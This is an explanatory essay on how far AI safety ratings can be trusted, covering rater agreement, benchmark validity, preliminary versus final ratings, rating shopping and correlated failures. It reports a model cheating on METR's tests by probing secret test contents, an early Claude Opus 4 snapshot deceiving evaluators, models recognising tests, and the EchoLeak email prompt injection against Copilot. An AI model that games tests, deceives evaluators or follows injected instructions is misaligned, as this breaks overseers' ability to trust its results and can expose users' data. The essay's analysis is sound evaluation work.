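The institute's grades contain some evidence of this kind. According to eWeek, each grade is an average of seven experts' assessments, so the seven marks behind a C+ would show whether the experts broadly agreed or whether some gave an A and others an F. Changes between editions are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and it takes this to mean that Meta improved and xAI declined. It may well be right, but stricter graders or different evidence could also move a company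 two or three places in so short a list.

Two raters can also seem to agree by chance when they rank only a few companies. Statisticians measure agreement between two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. If two raters ranked nine companies at random, the correlation would be at least 0.5 or at most −0.5 about one time in six.

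In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that comparing safety benchmarks for AI agents on too few models can give a misleading correlation. Among seven models, those that scored higher on one benchmark tended to score lower on another, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation between the same two benchmarks was 0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

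### One set of results, three scores

Two raters with the same transcripts may also count different things as failures. METR (2026) gives a clear example in its June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. But METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. In another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

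METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has some merit. The standard rule counts the attempt as a failure because a model that reads the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have solved the task honestly without a shortcut, so this rule may understate what it can do. Discarding these attempts seems neutral, but it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes mixes programming skill with skill at finding flaws in a test, although someone worried about hacking may care about both.

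Transformer notes that under the standard rule, the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The most generous rule gives a value of over 270 hours, about 24 times as high. METR considers none of the three values robust, and the highest is far outside the range in which it trusts its own tasks. It also believes the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another rater could get a different result even with the same scoring rule.

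Even so, METR does not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so another rater may not be able to check all the evidence.

### How Kim and colleagues tested their framework

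Agreement between raters matters especially when a grade depends on interviews. In the Carnegie Mellon framework, one assessor's harsh judgement can lower the overall opinion.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems and interviewed eleven people who had worked on them or used them. Four worked for a large private company that had built and already withdrawn a tool for tagging business documents. The other seven were involved with a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. Two members of the research team carried out both assessments.

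The researchers used interviews from the first case to design the maturity matrix, applied the matrix to the same tool, and then revised their interview questions. The housing tool was the better test because the framework was largely in place by then.

Both assessments found real problems. The team behind the document tool had gone ahead with very little evidence that it was technically feasible, partly because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI. One of the tool's designers said the team had built something "no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know the model's downstream effects but had no way to find out. However, the document tool had already failed when it was assessed, which makes weaknesses easier to find, so its case doesn't show that assessors would have caught them before release.

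The researchers also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, found through their own contacts, industry organisations and referrals. Each expert saw a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most considered it sound and expected professionals to be able to use it. But three thought mistakes could arise from gaps in assessors' skills, inconsistent judgements between assessors, or not knowing in advance what information an assessment needs. One of them said such errors could be "quite severe", depending on the system.

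Kim and colleagues say their evidence is exploratory and does not settle whether the framework is effective. They did not collect data, performance records or documentation from either system, so the half of the scores that concerns outcomes remains largely untested. They also did not interview anyone from the communities affected by the systems.

They also did not have two teams grade the same system independently. Two researchers compared how they had classified the content of three interview transcripts and found substantial agreement, but they were comparing interview themes, not grades. They write that showing the framework works would require a randomised study that follows organisations over time and compares those that use it with those that don't.

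### Whether the test measures the hazard

Two raters could agree perfectly on a score that doesn't measure what its name suggests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looks for this problem in HELM Safety, a leaderboard that combines five safety benchmarks into one score. The paper examines whether that score measures a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

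Four of the benchmarks seemed relevant. On three of them, the models on the leaderboard passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item, so the scores could hardly be used to distinguish the models. These three benchmarks might still be useful for weaker models. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, had enough variation to study.

If one trait determined the results on HarmBench, a single score for each AI model and the difficulty of each item should predict fairly well which items the model passes. The researchers fitted statistical models to part of the data from 81 AI models and 398 items, then used them to predict the rest. The best statistical model with one trait had a prediction error of 0.322, while one with three traits had an error of 0.258. The three traits corresponded to three kinds of item: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests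 inside a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

Two hypothetical models both score 75% on a 400-item test, one by failing 100 of the direct harmful requests and the other by failing all 100 copyright items. A buyer who saw only the score couldn't tell whether a model gives dangerous help or reproduces song lyrics.

A scoring rule can also rank a system with no ability above systems that have some. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its labels are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69.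 Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. Averaging accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe ones would have given the program 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

A benchmark's name can also mislead. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared across three benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest on AgentHarm. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's safety score doesn't count whether the agent refused, so an agent that attempts a harmful task but lacks the ability to complete it also looks safe. A more capable version with the same tendency could be dangerous.

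AgentHarm ranked models in broadly the same order as a separate test in which researchers used jailbreaks to request forbidden information. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, with a wide uncertainty interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests aim to measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement suggests that each captures some of it.

These checks do not link a score to actual harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, criticises treating measures such as refusal rates as real-world outcomes. Halving a toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm. Raters that use the same flawed benchmark will all repeat its mistake.

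### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead because a model may notice that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual because it seems to be watched, behave worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Any of these would also undermine the 3/*n* bound, which would then apply only to situations that the model takes for tests, however many clean trials a rater collects.

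*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models can recognise a test. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one could work poorly on another.

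The results are given as an AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in the study scored highest. Developers have since released newer models, which will be better at telling tests from real conversations if the trend has continued.

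But Li and colleagues asked the models directly. They regard the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly, and they did not measure whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Earlier research suggests that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it seems to be observed and when it does not. The paper also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they might be in a test. Both studies used only English.

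Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks for long-term goals. Both claims can be true, because a model can recognise tests and cheat on them without any plan beyond the task. Its test results would still be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

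### Ratings and later failures

Most buyers ultimately want to know whether products with better grades fail less often. No published study seems to have compared AI safety ratings with later incidents. The closest evidence is about benchmark scores, and it is discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites one study in which error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, and another in which medical models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

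A study of ratings would need a reliable count of failures, which doesn't exist yet. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls these figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. Incident counts also mix different kinds of events. The index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which combines several sources, includes actual harms, attempts at misuse that a company stopped, and allegations in lawsuits. The paper describes its index as a very noisy measure of how often frontier AI goes wrong. It also finds that use is growing substantially faster than incidents, so failures per use may be falling while the count rises.

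A simple comparison of ratings with known incidents could make careful companies look worse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents and found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them. Eight of the 30 had known incidents or reported security concerns, including products from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies with the most extensive safety reporting. Many people use these products and many researchers attack them, so their faults are more likely to be found. A researcher would have to adjust for how much people use each product and how closely outsiders examine it.

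The small number of rated products is a further obstacle. The Future of Life Institute, for example, grades nine companies. Suppose A-rated products have a 1% chance of serious failure in a year and C-rated products a 3% chance. A researcher would need to follow about 770 products in each grade for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if many of the products ran on the same model.

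Credit ratings are much easier to check than ratings of AI systems. Lenders record each default and its date, whatever the borrower's grade, so rating agencies can compare their grades with decades of defaults. To build a similar record for AI, someone would have to define a serious failure, make companies report it, and record which version of a system received each grade. A hospital group with ten AI products can't build that record alone, but an insurer or regulator that sees thousands of products could.

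## Preliminary and final ratings

A rating applies to the version that the rater tested, but developers often keep changing a system until release and afterwards. A rater may therefore issue a preliminary rating and later a final one, as bond rating agencies have done for decades.

### How a bond rating becomes final

Suppose a bank wants to raise $500 million by selling bonds that it will repay from its customers' car loan payments. It sends a rating agency a draft contract, data on the loans and the planned size of a cash reserve for missed payments. Analysts estimate how many borrowers might default and whether the reserve would cover the losses, and a committee votes on a preliminary rating. The three largest agencies label these ratings to distinguish them from final ones: S&P adds "prelim", Moody's "(P)" for provisional, and Fitch "EXP" for expected.

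The bank then offers the bonds to investors, often with a report from the agency explaining its preliminary rating. Investors want to know the likely rating before they commit money, and the bank can't finish the contract until it knows what interest rate they will accept. In the meantime, the bank may change the terms, for example by replacing some of the loans or cutting the reserve from 5% of the total to 3%.

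At closing, the bank signs the contract and takes the investors' money. The agency compares the signed documents with the drafts and issues a final rating, which may differ from the preliminary one. In many deals the sale depends on the bonds getting the promised rating. If the smaller reserve lowers the rating from AA to A, the investors don't have to buy. They can therefore rely fairly safely on the preliminary rating while the bank is still negotiating.

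### The equivalents in AI

AI raters have no standard procedure for issuing preliminary and final ratings. The closest thing to a preliminary rating is an outside test of an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training finishes. These tests often produce a report or recommendation instead of a grade.

Companies that want a certificate for how they manage AI can also get an early opinion. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Pre-Certification* describes an informal review in which a body that also issues the certificates checks whether a company is ready for the formal audit and points out gaps that could make it fail. The review has no formal consequences, so a company can be open about its weaknesses. However, a buyer who hears that a supplier has "completed a BSI assessment" should ask whether it was the informal review or the formal audit.

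| | Bond | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the preliminary rating | Draft contract and current loans | Early checkpoint, or a review before certification |
| What the seller does next | Offers the bond to investors | Fixes, delays, restricts or releases the system |
| Basis of the final rating | Signed contract | Released version and configuration |
| Afterwards | The contract limits what the bank can change | The developer can usually change the system at any time |

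The last row probably shows the most important difference. A bank that has signed for a 5% reserve can't cut it to 3% the following week, but the company that sells the hospital group its letter-drafting product may be able to replace the language model overnight, and the hospital might not notice.

### What can change after an early test

Further training can make a model more capable, safer, or both. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a network range, a practice network for attack exercises. The model finished the range in 3 of 10 runs. A later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, which looks like a doubling of its ability.

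| | Runs finished | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The two versions finished nine of the 20 runs between them. If they were equally capable and chance alone decided which nine runs succeeded, one version would finish at least three more runs than the other about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the Institute would have needed more than 40 runs of each version.

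The later checkpoint may well be better, but there are too few runs to distinguish improvement from luck. One complete run is enough to show that a model can finish the range, so a rater who only wanted to know whether the ability existed could have stopped at the first success. Showing that a model has improved, or that a fix has made it safer, takes many more runs.

Further training can also remove a fault. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in situations where deceiving people would help the model reach its goal. The snapshot deceived them so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing it, even for use inside the company. In its system card for the model, Anthropic attributed the result largely to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions. The company had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. Anthropic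 said later training had largely fixed the problem.

Apollo's advice was about the snapshot, and the assurance about the released model came from Anthropic, its developer. Anthropic may have been right, but a buyer who wanted an independent final rating would have needed Apollo or another rater to repeat the tests on the released model.

Safeguards may differ too. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The public version has them switched on. Testing without them shows what the model could do for someone who got past them, but not how often the public version would help an attacker.

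A rater needs results both with and without the classifiers, and the two can be far apart. Suppose an unprotected model completes an attack in 30% of attempts, and the classifiers block 95% of the requests. If the blocked requests would have been as likely to succeed as the others, the protected model completes the attack in 1.5% of attempts. But an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifiers, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

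**Tools** give a model new ways to fail. In 2025 the security company Aim described EchoLeak, an attack on the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email along with the company's internal files and leak the files' contents. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. A test of the language model alone could not have found it, because the attack depended on Copilot's access to emails and files. Similarly, a rating of the letter-drafting product is weak evidence of what will happen once the hospital lets it read incoming mail.

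A company can change a product without changing the model by editing the **system prompt**, the standing instructions it gives the model. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had added old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company said that the underlying language model was not the cause. A rater who had tested that model a week earlier could have assessed it accurately and still missed the failure.

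### What developers do with an early result

An early result is most useful if the developer still has time to act on it. The developer can fix the system, as Anthropic did by training Claude Opus 4 further. It can also delay the release, as OpenAI did in July 2025 when it postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Delay is especially valuable for open-weight models because a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The developer can also restrict the system, for instance by blocking some requests, as OpenAI does with Astra, or by admitting only selected customers. Or it can release the system unchanged, because the result was good or because it accepts the risk.

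If the developer fixes the system, the preliminary rating no longer describes what customers will get. The rater has to test again, preferably with new questions. Suppose the letter-drafting product makes mistakes in 30 of 1,000 test letters, and the seller corrects those 30 cases one by one. The product will now get a perfect score on the same letters, but it might still make mistakes in 25 of 1,000 new ones.

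The developer may also ignore a bad result. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, argues that a company whose model fails an evaluation should have to make the model safe or not release it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks. Bond investors can refuse to buy if the final rating falls short, while most AI buyers never learn that an early version failed.

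### The 30-day window

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order did not give the government authority to approve or block a launch.

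The White House finalised the framework on 3 August. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The review may help the government, but it gives buyers no rating because they don't see the criteria or the verdicts.

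A column in Semafor defends some of the secrecy, arguing that the government doesn't yet have a mature method to hide. It says the main benefit is early notice of new capabilities for cyberattack and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway. AI safety advocates reply that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

Thirty days is also a short time for two stages of testing. It contains about 21 working days, and a thorough independent evaluation often takes 20 or more, so an evaluator who started on the first day would finish just before release. That is enough time to issue a warning, or to confirm the rating of a model that the developer has stopped changing, but probably not enough to make a serious fix by retraining the model and then fully test it again.

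### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar window in July 2026, but its verdict could be binding. In an essay, he called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises US brokerage firms under government oversight. TechCentral reports that AI companies would fund the body and that most members of its board of technical experts would be independent. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and deception.

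At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market", as Hassabis puts it in ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. The rule would cover foreign and open models, but start-ups and universities whose models are below the frontier would be exempt. Developers would also work with the body to fix critical weaknesses found after release.

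The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, is sceptical of voluntary compliance. According to TechCentral, he said comparable international financial bodies worked because ignoring them carried real penalties.

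Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, was disappointed that the body would evaluate whether models are dangerous with "no plan for what to do once they are". A ban on release in the US would partly address this, but a developer could still use the model internally or release it elsewhere.

To issue a binding verdict, the body would also need a rule for changes to the model during the 30 days. If a developer submits a checkpoint on the first day and continues training, the body will have passed a model that nobody releases. It could require the developer to stop changing the model, which would delay the developer by a month but give a clear result. Or it could allow minor changes and repeat some of the tests at the end, but then someone would have to decide which changes are minor.

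Hassabis wanted the body to be working by the end of 2026. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was creating a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). But the plan has moved away from his design. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the three companies now intend to set up the authority without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

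The authority would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. In September, its working group had not yet decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to the US government's testing centre, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round.

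The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but it does not appear to have launched by 4 December. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He has said he will spend more time on policy. For now, developers can release a frontier model in the US without passing any outside rater's test.

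### What a final rating should specify

A final rating should let a buyer check whether the system in use is the one that the rater tested. For the hospital group's letter-drafting product, it might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Product version 4.2, on the language model's snapshot of 3 November 2026 |
| Configuration | System prompt 17, output filter on, can read patient records, can't send letters |
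| Intended use | Drafts that a doctor checks |
| Expiry | 3 May 2027 |
| Events that reopen the rating | New model or permission, changed filter or system prompt, serious incident, new attack that works on the product |

Raters need to identify the version carefully because developers often offer a model under a general name and later move that name to a newer snapshot. A product that uses the general name can then change without any action by its seller. If anyone can download the model as a file, the rater can also publish a hash, a short code computed from the file. A buyer who computes a different code has a different file. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the buyer usually has to rely on the developer to say which version it is.

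A rating should expire even if the product does not change, because attackers learn new methods, hospitals start to prescribe new medicines, and staff may check the drafts less carefully once they trust them. Applying a rating to a similar model requires separate evidence.

AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, partly addresses this by repeating its tests. Schellman (2026), the standard's first authorised auditor, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and that agents are tested every quarter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company does the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence.

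Quarterly testing limits how long a new fault can go unnoticed, if the tests can detect it. If a seller changes an agent the day after a test, customers will use the new version for almost three months before the next test. If changes come at random times, the average wait is about six weeks. A seller that updates its agent monthly would have only one version in three tested. The hospital group could shorten the wait by asking for a short test after every update and a full test each quarter.

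Some events need a response before the next quarter. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its launch. According to Anthropic's account in TechCentral, they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. The US commerce secretary put Fable 5 and a related model under export controls, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no established rules or protocol.

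Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same. Rules for reopening a final rating could have specified in advance who would retest the model, how quickly, and what customers could do in the meantime, though they would not have settled the dispute. The evidence about rival models would also have been a reason to reopen those models' ratings.

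### Rating shopping

A seller can misuse preliminary ratings by asking several raters for an opinion and publishing only the most favourable one. This practice, called rating shopping, works even if every rater is honest and, on average, correct.

Suppose three equally good raters score the letter-drafting product. Its true score is 75, and each rater's score differs from it by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The average bias of the highest score follows in three steps:

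1. The average gap between two such scores is 2*s*/√π, or about 1.13*s*.
2. With three scores, the gap between the highest and the lowest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs. On average it is therefore 1.5 × 1.13*s*, or about 1.69*s*.
3. The errors are symmetrical, so the highest score is on average as far above the truth as the lowest is below it. Half of 1.69*s* is about 0.85*s*.

With an *s* of 4 points, the best of three scores averages 78.4. If a B starts at 80, shopping also makes an undeserved B much more likely:

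| Raters asked | Average of the highest score | Chance that at least one gives a B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 11% |
| 2 | 77.3 | 20% |
| 3 | 78.4 | 28% |
| 5 | 79.7 | 43% |

A developer can get the same effect with a single rater by submitting several checkpoints and publishing the best result. Choosing the best checkpoint is sensible, but its score is probably too high because luck helped it win. A new test of the chosen checkpoint removes this bias. If the developer shopped among raters instead, a new test by the chosen rater doesn't fully solve the problem, because that rater may be more lenient than the others.

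If the raters' errors are correlated, the seller gains less from shopping among raters. With a correlation of *r* between any two raters' errors, the bias is about 0.85*s* × √(1 − *r*), so an *r* of 0.5 reduces it to 0.60*s*. But the raters then share part of their error, so if all three have overlooked the same hazard, even a buyer who sees all three scores will get too favourable a picture.

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves companies room to shop for a lenient auditor. The companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord does not name the auditors or set detailed technical standards for what they must test. A company could discuss its systems with three firms and hire the one that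 seemed easiest to satisfy, especially since the company will probably pay for the audit.

In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission tried to expose this practice in the bond market. It proposed that companies using a credit rating to sell securities in a registered offering should disclose any preliminary ratings they had obtained from other agencies, including unpublished ratings and oral indications. An investor could then have learned that a bond advertised as AA had got only an A elsewhere.

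The Commission never adopted the proposal. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, removed an exemption that had protected agencies from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in offering documents. The large agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. This threatened to halt registered sales of bonds backed by loans, whose offering documents had to include ratings, so the Commission's staff allowed issuers to leave them out. The proposed rule applied when issuers used ratings in such documents, so it would have covered far fewer sales.

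AI raters could require something similar by contract. Before issuing a final rating, a rater could ask the developer to list every other rater that had tested the system, then publish that list with the grade. The main objection is that this could discourage early testing, because a developer that asked five raters to look for faults might seem worse than one that asked a single friendly rater. Limiting the list to tests of the released version would avoid most of that problem, because developers could still get private advice on earlier checkpoints. But a developer could then avoid disclosure by having several raters test a nearly finished checkpoint, choosing the most favorable one, and making one small change before release.

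## Why accurate separate ratings can understate joint failure

Suppose all ten of the hospital group's products have correct final ratings. Each rating gives the risk manager a separate failure probability, which is the chance that one product fails, regardless of whether the others fail. To work out how often several will fail in the same year, she also needs the failure correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the products fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

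Correlation does not change the expected number of failures. Ten products that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year will together average one failure per decade at any value of *r*. But with a higher *r*, the failures cluster, so there are more years with no failures and more years with several. The individual ratings are still right, but combining them as if the failures were independent understates the chance of several failures in the same year.

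### One system backing up another

Suppose the hospital group buys a second scan-reading product as a backup for the first, and each product, taken separately, has a 1% probability, *p*, of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same year is *p*², which is 0.01%, or once in 10,000 years on average.

To include correlation, write 1 for a year in which a product fails and 0 for any other year. The correlation between the two products' records is then

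*r* = (P(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging this gives the chance of a joint failure:

P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 1% and *r* = 0.3, the probability of joint failure is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.31%. This is about 31 times the probability if failures were independent, and means a joint failure about once every 330 years on average.

| Failure correlation | Both fail | Exactly one fails | Neither fails | Expected failures per year |
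|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.98% | 98.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 1.39% | 98.31% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.02 |

If the first product fails, the chance that the backup fails in the same year is about 31% at *r* = 0.3, compared with 1% if the failures are independent.

Correlation between failures is harmful if the hospital needs only one of the two systems to work, but helpful if it needs both. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers two steps of an AI agent that each fail 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, the chance that at least one step fails would be 9.75%, and the chance that both fail would be 0.25%. With the correlation measured on the agent, about 0.3, the first figure falls to 8.33% and the second rises to 1.67%. A safeguard that needs at least one of the steps to work is therefore 6.7 times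 as likely to fail as it would be if the failures were independent.

The correlation can be much higher when two agents run on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 and advises against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents. At that level, a backup for a product with a 1% failure probability would reduce the risk only to 0.92%.

### Twenty systems with one shared cause

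Now take an insurer that covers twenty AI products, each with a separate failure probability of 5% a year. It expects one failure a year and can pay for up to four. If the failures are independent, the chance of five or more is

1 − Σ C(20, *k*) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 4

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* products out of twenty. The result is about 0.26%.

Suppose instead that half of each product's risk comes from a single shared cause, such as an outage at the company that hosts all twenty. This cause has a 2.5% chance each year of disabling every product. In other years each product fails independently with a probability of about 2.6%, which keeps its total risk at 5%. The chance of five or more failures is now about 2.5%, nearly ten times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

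The insurer would probably not notice the risk of joint failure from a few years of claims. The chance of a year without failures is 58%, compared with 36% if the products were independent, so the insurer's record will usually look better.

Engineers call this the beta-factor model, where β is the fraction of each system's risk that comes from the shared cause, here 0.5. The model comes from reactor safety, where one fault can disable a plant's spare pumps, valves and generators together. K. N. Fleming developed it at General Atomic, a reactor company, in work that includes *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, it was the first model of shared causes that analysts used in practical risk studies. The model uses only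 β and the ordinary failure rate, and estimates of β vary surprisingly little between very different kinds of equipment.

The model's crudest assumption is that the shared cause always disables every component. Records from nuclear plants show that it often disables only some. According to the Commission's guide, the model is reasonably accurate for up to three or four redundant components but usually overstates the risk for larger groups.

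That warning is about losing the whole group, but an insurer that can pay for four failures is concerned about five or more. Suppose the shared event is twice as likely, at 5% a year, but each product has an even chance of surviving it. The event still adds 2.5 percentage points to each product's annual risk. All twenty products will now almost never fail together, but the chance of five or more failures in a year doubles to about 5%.

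Someone also has to decide which systems a shared cause could reach. Reactor analysts group components by similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned in a later report that uncertainty in this kind of modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the risk. The hospital group could also overestimate its risk if it treated all ten products as one group because they all use "AI".

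The beta-factor model also leaves out cascades, in which one failure causes the next. Zio (2025), in a lecture on dependent failures, contrasts the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which was a shared cause, with the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, where failing components shifted their load onto others. A hospital could have a small cascade if one scan-reading product stopped working and staff sent all its scans to another that couldn't handle the volume.

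Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied the model to AI. Three language models read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard statements, and a program kept each statement that a majority reported. The researchers varied the share of the best model's risk that came from a cause common to all three. When they raised this share from 0 to 100%, their upper estimate of the system's failure probability rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%.

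The effect was small because the best model rarely failed, and a cause that makes all three models fail can't occur more often than the best one fails. Most of the system's risk came from the two weaker models outvoting the best one. The vote-counting program mattered more than the shared cause. If it failed on 5% of inputs, the upper estimate rose to 10.8% even with no shared cause. These figures come from only nine chemicals, and the calculation counts any two model failures as a failure of the vote, even when the two models make different mistakes.

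### Good years and bad years

Many shared influences are milder than an outage. If attackers are unusually active one year, every product is a little more likely to fail, but none is certain to. The one-factor model from credit risk describes this kind of influence.

In *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, Vasicek (2002) considers a bank with many loans, in which a borrower defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan is due. All the borrowers depend partly on the same economy. For AI systems, the equivalent of a borrower's assets is a hidden risk score, and a system fails if its score falls below a threshold. The model has three steps:

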